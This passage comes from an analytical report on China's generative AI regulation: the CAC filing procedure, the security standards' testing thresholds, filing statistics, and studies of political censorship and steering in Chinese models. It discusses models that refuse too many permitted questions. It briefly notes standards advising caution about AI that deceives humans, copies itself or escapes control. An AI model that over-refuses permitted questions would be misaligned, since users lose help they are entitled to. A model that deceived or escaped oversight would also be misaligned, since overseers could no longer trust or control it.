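Commentators drew three different conclusions from the final text. *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes a retreat. It argues that the CAC, which was used to putting security first, "had to back down" because it was now regulating a technology at the centre of competition with the United States. MERICS ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. The research exemption and the weaker accuracy clauses are the best evidence for this reading.

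However, the gap between the draft and the final rules exaggerates how far the CAC retreated if the agency wrote the draft in a hurry or asked for more than it expected to get. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control while many firms were entering the market. The CAC also kept the provisions that mattered most to its mandate, which were the political content clause, the provider's liability and the assessment of influential services.

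Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, went further than MERICS, arguing in the Taipei Times that the government was trying to bolster its AI industry and that regulation would help Chinese firms in the short term. She could point to Articles 5 and 6, which encourage innovation and cooperation, and to the rules' narrower scope. She also noted that the CAC cleared eight companies to launch chatbots within about two weeks of their taking effect.

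The articles on promotion are weaker support than they seem. They give companies no money or enforceable rights, and the draft already contained a similar sentence. Zhang's comparison with other countries is more useful. American firms faced copyright and privacy lawsuits, and European regulators were investigating OpenAI, while she expected Chinese courts and agencies to be lenient with domestic developers. In a race, the burden of a country's rules matters relative to the burden on its rivals. A Chinese company could face serious censorship requirements and still be no worse off than a foreign competitor with expensive legal problems.

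Huw Roberts and Emmie Hine, doctoral researchers at Oxford and Bologna, disagreed with both. In Asia Times, they called the softening a red herring for anyone trying to predict Chinese policy. They argued that draft AI rules in China often change after consultation, and that the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms had lost explicit protections against discrimination in the same way. They accepted that the 2023 changes were arguably larger. But they said officials were still building a system of AI oversight, including an early draft of what might become a general AI law, and that the end of the campaign against technology companies was a separate matter.

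Article 4 supports them, as do additions that commentators on the softening tend to overlook: the duties on users, the reports to the authorities and the power to block foreign services. Their forecast has partly held up. China went on to regulate the labelling of AI content and then AI companions, but the general law has taken much longer. The Carnegie Endowment found that China had delayed it in favour of small changes to existing rules, and in July 2026 the NDRC was still announcing faster work on it.

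The three readings rest on different clauses, so they conflict less than they seem to. MERICS is right that the CAC reduced the burden on model developers, and Roberts and Hine are right that political oversight stayed in place. Zhang's claim of active support needs evidence from outside the text of the rules, such as state spending and how the state treats companies that break them.

The drafting history counts most heavily against the idea that Beijing values every form of control above speed, because such a government would have had no reason to abandon the retraining deadline or exempt research. The revisions are roughly what we would expect if Beijing set a minimum level of political compliance and then removed other obstacles to progress. They also fit a government that weighs control against speed, since hardly any of the concessions gave up much control.

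### What the research exemption leaves free

The exemption may have been less of a reversal than it appears in the table. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft covers research and development itself. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules cover only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. Likewise, the draft required a security assessment only before a public launch. On the narrower reading, the final text made an existing limit explicit, and Asia Society calls the change a clarification.

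Chinese lawyers still welcomed the exemption. In a note on the final text, lawyers at Han Kun wrote that it greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own work. Their relief suggests that the draft had not clearly excluded research.

Whatever the draft meant, the drafters could have brought model development under the rules but explicitly chose not to. This is evidence against the view that Beijing puts control ahead of progress, though weaker than a limit on private training would have been as evidence for it. The CAC may have been staying within its remit, and it gave up little control by exempting research, since a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use cannot spread forbidden ideas to the public.

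The exemption probably extends to much of the business market. MERICS gives medical diagnosis and the automation of industrial processes as examples of uses outside the rules. Abiri and Huang had doubted that business uses were exempt, because "the public" in Chinese law can include companies. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and the supply of generative AI from one organisation to another. Although the opinion is not a rule, the CAC probably would not have published one that contradicted its plans. Business services can still fall under the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, which Sun and Zeng note are not limited to services for the public.

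Under the exemption, a frontier developer can use a new model to write software or speed up its own research, and add political post-training and filters only to the version it releases. A service offered only to users abroad also falls outside Article 2. The content rules can therefore delay or change a public product in China while the developer keeps making its models more capable.

But China's leading AI companies also want public users, so they must eventually account for how they built their models. A sensible company will plan for that from the start, because keeping records during training is much easier than reconstructing them afterwards. Launching late also means losing revenue and user feedback. However, Article 7 contains no separate political test for training data. The technical standards that followed are more detailed, and the Carnegie Endowment describes the requirements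 as clearer for developers but still highly burdensome.

The same exemption makes the Interim Measures poor evidence of caution about loss of control. Loss of control could happen during internal testing or use, well before any public launch, so rules meant to guard against it would have covered work inside the laboratory.

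## What developers must do before launch, and the filing record

A company loses the research exemption when it opens a model to the public, and must then deal with the CAC. The CAC has supplemented the security assessment and algorithm filing in Article 17 with a much more demanding procedure, in which officials test the model before launch. The difficulty and length of that procedure, and the consequences of skipping it, show better than the wording of the rules how much speed Beijing gives up for control.

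### From algorithm filing to public listing

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through it. The lawyers contradicted each other on some details and the CAC kept changing the process, so these steps describe a typical case.

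1. The company files its algorithm in the online registry that the 2022 rules created. This takes four documents, according to Guangzhou's city government, in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment, and the text that the registry will publish.
2. The company tests its model against the security standard and prepares the papers for model filing. They include the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
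3. It submits the papers to the provincial office of the CAC and sets up test accounts, so that officials can question the model before the public can.
4. Officials test the model. If they are unhappy with its answers, the company fine-tunes it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The provincial office passes the file up to the central CAC for a decision.
6. The CAC gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

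Some of the lawyers believed the CAC hired outside agencies to do the testing. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded the documents. But all the insiders expected the tests to focus on forbidden content.

Algorithm filing is mostly a formality. The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, so it is more like registering than getting a permit. The CAC was already accepting these filings for generative AI before it issued the Interim Measures. In June 2023 it published a list of 41 companies, including affiliates of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

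Model filing came later and did not replace algorithm filing. Lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners call the result a "dual filing" requirement. A generative product needs both filings, while a product with no generative functions needs only the algorithm filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

Scholars have disagreed about whether model filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan found that regulators accepted a registration only once they were satisfied with the model, which made registration work like a licence. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots and image generators. A company cannot launch while officials are still asking for changes, so the CAC can delay a product for as long as it likes.

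Supervision continues after launch. Providers must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). They must also report serious incidents. Under a 2025 guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee, as summarised by Mondaq, a grave breach of core socialist values is as serious as a large data leak. The provider must tell the authorities immediately if such incidents happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have harmful social effects.

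### The lighter route for applications

A company that builds on someone else's filed model can often avoid the full procedure. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from the consultancy AppInChina, which procedure a product needs depends mainly on who controls the underlying model.

| Product | Usual procedure |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that runs on the company's own model | Model filing |
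| Open-weight model that the company runs itself | Model filing |
| Any model whose parameters the company has changed | Model filing |
| App that calls a filed model over the internet | Application registration |
| App that lets a filed model search the company's documents | Often application registration |
| App that calls a foreign model with no Chinese filing | Application registration generally unavailable |
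| Tool for the company's own employees | Generally neither |

Local CAC offices handle application registration. A company that registers an application remains responsible for its content controls, labels and users' behaviour, but the developer of the underlying model has already done most of the testing.

This arrangement also gives Chinese developers a protected market, so content control brings the leading Chinese laboratories some customers as well as burdens. A start-up in Shanghai that wants to launch a writing assistant quickly has a strong reason to pay Alibaba or DeepSeek for access to a filed model, and little chance of building on an American one.

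### What the security standard tests

Two documents have set the pre-launch tests. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February of that year. The second, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard with nearly the same name that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

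Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, which repeat the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial offences, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures of quality, inaccuracy and unreliability, which matter only for sensitive uses such as medicine.

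The first controls apply to training data. Before a company collects text from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use the source. It repeats the check after collecting the data, then filters all the remaining data. For the final assessment, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

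These limits would rule out a dissident website but leave most of the world's text available. Companies may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither document defines "reasonably". TC260 also banned the use of any information that China's cybersecurity laws block. On a broad reading, that ban would have excluded Wikipedia and much of the foreign press. The section on data sources in the 2025 standard has no such ban. If regulators apply the text as written, this omission matters more for capability than anything else in the standard, because it leaves more useful knowledge in the pretraining data.

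Each company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and moral risks, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself.

The company also writes at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke forbidden answers and puts 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 2025 standard defines the model's output as the text it produces before any other processing. Taken literally, that means a developer cannot pass by attaching a filter to an unaligned model, so some of the political alignment has to be in the parameters. It also means that up to one in ten of the model's unfiltered answers may break the rules.

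### A limit on refusals as well as on forbidden answers

The standard also requires a test of whether the model refuses the right questions. The company writes two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each for the test. The model must refuse at least 95% of the banned questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The 2024 document already set both limits.

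The permitted questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. So a chatbot that changes the subject whenever China's political system comes up should fail.

Here are two invented models, both tested on samples of the minimum size.

| Test | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training items, out of 4,000 | 3,840 (96%) | 3,880 (97%) | 3,960 (99%) |
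| Clean answers, out of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) | 985 (98.5%) |
| Banned questions refused, out of 300 | 285 (95%) | 288 (96%) | 299 (99.7%) |
| Permitted questions refused, out of 300 | at most 15 (5%) | 9 (3%) | 36 (12%) |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Model B censors better on every measure, but it fails because it also refused 36 ordinary questions. A government that always put control ahead of usefulness would have chosen Model B. The standard instead resembles the earlier description of control as a minimum. Developers must reach a fixed level of compliance, but they gain nothing by exceeding it and can fail if their models refuse too many ordinary questions as a result.

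However, the limit on refusals protects usefulness only narrowly, because reciting the official position counts as an answer. The company also writes the questions, so it can choose permitted ones that its model handles well. The CAC's own tests may also be stricter than the published pass marks. If officials keep sending a model back until its answers about Xi Jinping are perfect, the real minimum is higher than 90%.

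Failing a test doesn't necessarily disqualify a company. TC260 let a company assess itself and report that it did not meet a requirement, as long as it explained why and described its plan to comply. If the company prepared the report in-house, at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, had to sign it. This makes it easier to hold someone to account later, which may worry a company more than the pass marks do.

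Neither document limits how capable a model may become. TC260 came closest, in a sentence asking providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It attached no test to this advice, and none of the 31 risks corresponds to it. The 2025 standard leaves this advice out of its requirements. A model that could escape its developer's control would still pass if its answers about the party were acceptable.

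### What the filing counts measure

The CAC regularly announces how many services have completed model filing, and this table combines its figures from several reports. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the 2023 total, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the 2024 figures. Xinhua covers March 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the end of that year. The 2026 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), a second Digital Policy Alert notice for March and April, Sabio for June, and ABC Color for August and October. The monthly averages are calculated from these totals, and the first average counts from 15 August 2023, when the Interim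 Measures took effect.

| Period | New model filings | Average per month | Total filed | Total applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Dec 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 44 | 15 | 346 | – |
| Apr–Dec 2025 | 402 | 45 | 748 | 435 |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | 48 | 24 | 796 | 481 |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 72 | 36 | 868 | 530 |
| May–Jun 2026 | 120 | 60 | 988 | 598 |
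| Jul–Aug 2026 | 124 | 62 | 1,112 | 731 |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | 133 | 67 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC now accepts nearly five times as many services a month as it did in late 2023. Application registration has grown even faster. New registrations overtook new model filings in July and August 2026, by 133 to 124, and reached 224 in September and October. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings. It has evidently found a way to process more of them, which suggests that it didn't want the queue to hold the industry back.

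But the totals are a poor measure of how many models China has. The CAC lists services, and ABC Color notes that the figures match neither the number of models nor the number of companies. One company can file several services, many services can run on copies of the same open-weight model, and a model that is never released does not appear.

The totals also don't show how often the CAC rejects filings, because it publishes only the successful ones. As one of the lawyers pointed out to Bit Wise, a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again, possibly for a long time. The Chinese technology site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process. The CAC had not necessarily rejected the other 55%, since academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

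Local pride may also raise the number of filed models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has more than 200 of them, about 30% of the national total. A city that treats filings as an economic achievement has good reason to help its companies through the procedure.

### Qian's study of 6,000 filings

*China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the most detailed study of the registries. It analyses more than 6,000 entries up to November 2025. Its total is much higher than the CAC's count of model filings because it combines the list of generative AI services with the much larger registry of deep synthesis algorithms.

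She argues that the entries contradict the popular view that the state is directing a race to build the most powerful AI possible. Private companies have filed most of the models since 2023. State-owned firms have filed far fewer, with seven from the computing group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Most leading developers file products for particular markets. Alibaba's filings lean towards shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, are among the minority that focus on large general-purpose text models. Public hospitals had launched only five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks only seven customer service assistants.

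This is good evidence about the industry as a whole but not about whether the best laboratories are racing. Only a few companies need to reach the frontier, and they would be hard to notice in a registry of thousands of shopping tools and customer service bots. Private ownership doesn't rule out a race either, since the American companies at the frontier are also private.

The registry also leaves out most model updates, which matter most in a race. Qian found that it records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, as do the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A few developers refiled updated models in 2022 and 2023, but the registry has shown few updates since then. A laboratory could release a much stronger version of its model every three months without changing the number of entries.

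The first filing seems to cover the whole model family in most cases, so a leading developer faces the delay only once. This makes the filing requirement much less of a burden. If every new version had to go through the full procedure, Chinese companies would always offer their users older models than their rivals did. The standard does require a new in-house assessment after an important update, but the company can run it alongside its other tests.

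### How long approval takes

According to Qian, listing usually takes two to five months after filing, though this varies a lot by case. Products that use an existing model without changing it usually take two or three months. Her data show this lag after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. New products built on existing models surged about three months later, and newly developed models about six months later.

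Two well-known products took longer. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August. Only the last 16 days fell after the Interim Measures took effect, so the model filing can't explain most of the wait. Uncertainty about the rules probably explains more of it. The CAC had published a strict draft in April, and a sensible company would have waited for the final text before opening a chatbot to the whole country. Baidu may also have needed the time to improve the product or find enough computing power. But several companies launched as soon as the CAC cleared them, which suggests that at least some were ready and waiting for permission. Regulation therefore delayed Ernie Bot's public launch by at most 168 days, and probably by a matter of months.

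Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. The CAC announced the filing for iPhones on 15 July 2026, about 21 months later, and Shanghai's internet regulator announced the registration for tablets and laptops on 9 November. Apple planned to bring the features to Chinese users in December.

The content rules contributed to the delay, because Apple couldn't launch a service built around foreign models with no Chinese filing. It needed models that the CAC would accept, so it turned to Alibaba, whose Qwen model will answer users' requests through Siri. Apple also trained a separate language model for China with Alibaba's help. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the time spent negotiating that partnership and building the model was due to regulation and how much to ordinary business. But waiting for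 the filing explains little of the five months between the July filing and the planned iPhone launch in December.

Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Nubia and Samsung each completed a filing for a phone service on the same day as Apple, according to 植德律师事务所. The shared date suggests that the CAC was opening a new category for models that run on the phone itself, rather than singling out Apple. But some of the Chinese makers already had other AI services on the CAC's list, so Apple's users went without them for longer.

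Apple's case shows that the rules can keep a foreign product out of China for a long time. It is weak evidence about delays for Chinese laboratories, which design their models for these rules from the start. A better estimate for them is a wait of two to five months before the first launch, and they can keep training the next model during that time.

### What compliance costs small firms

Much of the work of filing is the same whatever the size of the company. A two-person start-up with its own text model needs as many keywords (10,000) and test questions (3,000) as Alibaba. Human reviewers have to judge at least 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal tests. If we assume, for illustration, that each item takes two minutes, this is about 187 hours, or a little over a month's work for one person. A company with more than one kind of data, such as text and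 images, has to check 4,000 pieces of each.

The testing would be a very small burden for Alibaba. A small company might manage it too, but it also has to write the questions, document where its data came from, pay staff to monitor the service and update the keyword list every week. Several months without revenue could easily hurt it more than any of these tasks. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to give better legal advice generally faces the full procedure because it has changed the parameters. If it used a filed model unchanged, it would probably need only the registration.

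The rules therefore push small firms towards building applications on large firms' models. That could slow China down over time, because small companies with unusual ideas about training sometimes overtake everyone else. The research exemption reduces this risk, since such companies need not deal with the CAC until they have something worth launching. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also promised to streamline model filing and lower companies' compliance costs.

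### Enforcement against unfiled services

Regulators act against services that skip the procedure. In July 2024, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or model filing and ordered them to stop. Mondaq describes failure to file and poor control of content as the two main grounds for penalties in this field.

The CAC took this nationwide in 2025 with a campaign against the misuse of AI. In the first phase, officials targeted unfiled models, tutorials and products for sale that broke the rules, and companies with weak controls on training data. In the second, they targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating others. By June 2025, 15 large platforms in Shanghai and the city's AI services had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and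 taken down more than 2,700 chatbots and other AI agents. Much of this concerned unauthorised copies of people's faces and voices, which many democracies also want to stop.

A second campaign began in April 2026, with failure to file or register first on its list of problems. Besides the 14,000 products mentioned earlier, officials dealt with more than 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, according to 植德律师事务所. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store, which makes it much harder for an unfiled app to reach users. The campaign may be one reason the monthly number of filings rose from 36 in March and April to 60 in May and June, although many of the companies in the May and June filings must have applied before it began.

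The CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, but even if only a fifth did, they outnumbered the 1,586 services and applications that had completed either procedure by the end of June 2026. The system evidently misses many small websites and apps but is much tighter for well-known companies, which cannot hide.

The cases Mondaq names involve little-known websites and a companion app called Zhumengdao, which Shanghai officials reprimanded over vulgar conversations. None involves a leading developer, so enforcement has not yet shown whether Beijing would punish a politically unreliable model if that meant stopping one of its best laboratories.

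## Tests of Chinese models: political answers and the cost to capability

The filing record shows what developers have to do before a launch, but not how their models answer users afterwards or how much ability the models lose because of the controls. Researchers outside China have put hundreds of political questions to Chinese models, and a few have compared a model's general ability with and without its political restrictions. The results on ability matter more for the forecast about racing, because they help show how much the controls slow developers down.

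### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). They put together 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

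A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Pan and Xu asked every question in 100 separate conversations with each model, or as many as they could with Baidu's Ernie Bot. They counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals. They classed answers that left out the key facts as completely inaccurate. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. These are the results for questions in Chinese.

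| Model | Tested in | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals is very large, but the gap in accuracy is less consistent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about as often as the GPT models, although BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it answered so few questions. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

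One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and praised the government for creating a "clean space" online. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship but accept that some may be ordinary errors, because language models often invent facts about subjects that rarely appear in their training data.

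Chinese models might also refuse more questions because they are weaker or more cautious in general. To check this, Pan and Xu picked 30 questions from the full set of 145 on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, such as regulations and some historical events. They used Baidu's censored search engine to confirm that the information was available. The Chinese models refused these 30 questions much less often, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. General weakness would have affected both these questions and the rest, so it can't explain most of the difference.

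### Steering instead of refusing

A count of refusals misses answers that are polite and fluent but avoid the subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such answers in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored articles, and compared its reasoning on each topic with its answer.

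For only 12 topics, or 1.9%, R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer. For another 72, about 11%, its reasoning included key words from the topic but its answer included none. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Topics about the legal system, politics and history were the most affected, while those about technology and the environment were unaffected.

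Some of the 72 may be false alarms, because the test only matches words and an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words in the question. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the answer V3 wrote with R1's. R1's answers were more likely than V3's to leave out words such as "transparency" and "objective". But V3 also censors political questions, so this comparison probably understates how much R1 leaves out.

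In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied steering, which means answering a question in a way that promotes the party's account. He asked nine small open-weight models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini scored the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure propaganda). These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Released | Questions refused, out of 16 | Average steering score of the other answers |
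|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

All nine models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western countries, such as one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Frank concludes that steering has replaced refusal as the main method of control. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore rate the newest Qwen models as completely uncensored.

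These results are stronger evidence that the models steer heavily than of how their behavior has changed between versions. Three questions account for the whole rise in refusals between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripted replies that Gemini also described as similar to refusals. AI graders are also imperfect, and in a related test they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human reviewers did. But human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 32 questions in Chinese as propaganda. The safest conclusion is that small Qwen models have heavily steered their answers in Chinese since at least 2024, and that the newest ones rarely refuse.

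Frank's screening of 46 models shows how misleading a small sample can be. With eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese politics 88 percentage points more often than matching Western topics, but with 32 questions the difference was nine points. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four had a difference of more than 20 points. The difference was 74 points for both Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B, 38 for Amazon's Nova (the only American model of the four), and 21 for a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Several other Chinese models showed little or no difference.

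### How much of this the rules explain

Censored answers could come from the content rules or from censored training text. A model trained on Chinese websites might repeat the official position even if its developer made no effort to follow the rules.

Pan and Xu compared answers in Chinese and English to separate these explanations. English text is much less censored than Chinese text, so if training text were the main cause, Chinese models should answer almost as freely in English as American ones do. The Chinese models refused fewer questions in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the developers trained their models to avoid these subjects in both languages.

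Training text still has its own effect on a model's answers. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked popular models that are not available in mainland China identical questions in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Every model showed signs of censorship bias when the questions were in Simplified characters. When asked about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people in Simplified characters but described mass detention and genocide in Traditional characters.

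These models did not have to satisfy Chinese regulators, so their training text is the most likely cause. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training, for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, and found content from 325 of them. A Chinese model would therefore probably repeat some official language even without the Interim Measures. But censored text seems to change the tone of answers more than it causes refusals, since the American models in Pan and Xu's study refused almost nothing.

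Not every test finds more censorship in Chinese. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers. The evidence for that is thin, since Qwen 2.5's and Kimi K2.5's scores each differed by only one question between the languages, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which may have produced less censored answers, as they did in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

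One early model provides weak evidence that the Interim Measures increased censorship. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before August 2023, and it refused only 10% of the questions, against 32% to 60% for the later Chinese models. But this is a single model, and its academic origins may have made it more open. Its developers were also already subject to China's long-standing censorship laws. Pan and Xu warn that their study compares existing models and cannot establish that regulation caused the differences.

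The CAC's account of its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI is more direct evidence. In a passage that Pan and Xu quote, the regulator reports that Baichuan, which makes the model of the same name, stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and DeepInsight Technology became more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This shows that companies changed their systems under pressure from the regulator, but not how much those systems' answers changed.

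Even so, Chinese law evidently does not make all models give the same political answers, and a company can publish one that is much more open than Qwen. Frank's reviewers rated 88% of answers in Chinese from GLM-4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as accurate and none as propaganda. A public chatbot built on GLM-4 might be stricter, because its owner can add filters.

### Where the suppression happens

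Much of the censorship that users encounter comes from filters outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025 for their paper *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, asked each version five times, and recorded the data passing between each service and the browser.

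Filters at Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once. Kimi's blocked 117, DeepSeek's 88, Qwen's 62 and those at ByteDance's Doubao 14. These figures leave out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao isn't necessarily the most open of the five, as its model may produce less that the filter would block.

The services filtered questions very consistently, but answers much less so. In 349 cases, a service blocked an answer to one version of a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five in only 29 of them. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent the browser a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, which the page then replaced with a warning about inappropriate content. The filter made the product worse but didn't affect the model's ability to answer the question.

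Other suppression is in the parameters. Frank ran open-weight models without a company's filters, and many still gave steered answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes both kinds of suppression in DeepSeek-R1. Post-training changed its parameters, and the official app adds filters that interrupt or replace answers. Lin argues that post-training does more than cover up a neutral model's answers, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Political alignment could therefore damage general ability.

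Models often retain the information they are supposed to censor. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused three of the 16 questions in Chinese. R1's reasoning likewise covered many topics that its answers left out. Missing training data therefore can't explain these refusals and omissions.

Frank also removed the political restrictions from four small models, three Chinese and one from Microsoft. Three of the four then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. But accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, because these models had already answered many of the questions correctly.

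The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse historical events, describing the wrong one in 39% of 96 answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank believes that in this model the restriction had become entangled with knowledge of the events. His changes may instead have been too strong, since 19% of the answers were incoherent. If Frank is right, some political alignment damages knowledge, or at least makes it hard to recover. But the damage he found concerned the censored history and does not show that Qwen3-8B was worse at mathematics or programming.

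### General ability after the restrictions are removed

The most useful test of whether political restrictions added in post-training reduce a model's capability uses a version of DeepSeek-R1 from which Perplexity, an American AI search company, removed them. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results. Perplexity first tested both versions on 1,000 questions about frequently censored topics. The original censored about 85% of them, and the altered version censored none. The original's rate is far higher than the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, probably because Perplexity's questions concentrated on forbidden topics and its graders also counted evasive answers as censored.

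Perplexity then ran both versions through four standard tests of general ability: MMLU, which covers knowledge of many academic subjects; DROP, a reading test; and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. If the political restrictions had reduced R1's general ability, removing them should have raised its scores. On the first three tests, the scores differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the altered version scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%, a difference of about a third of a problem.

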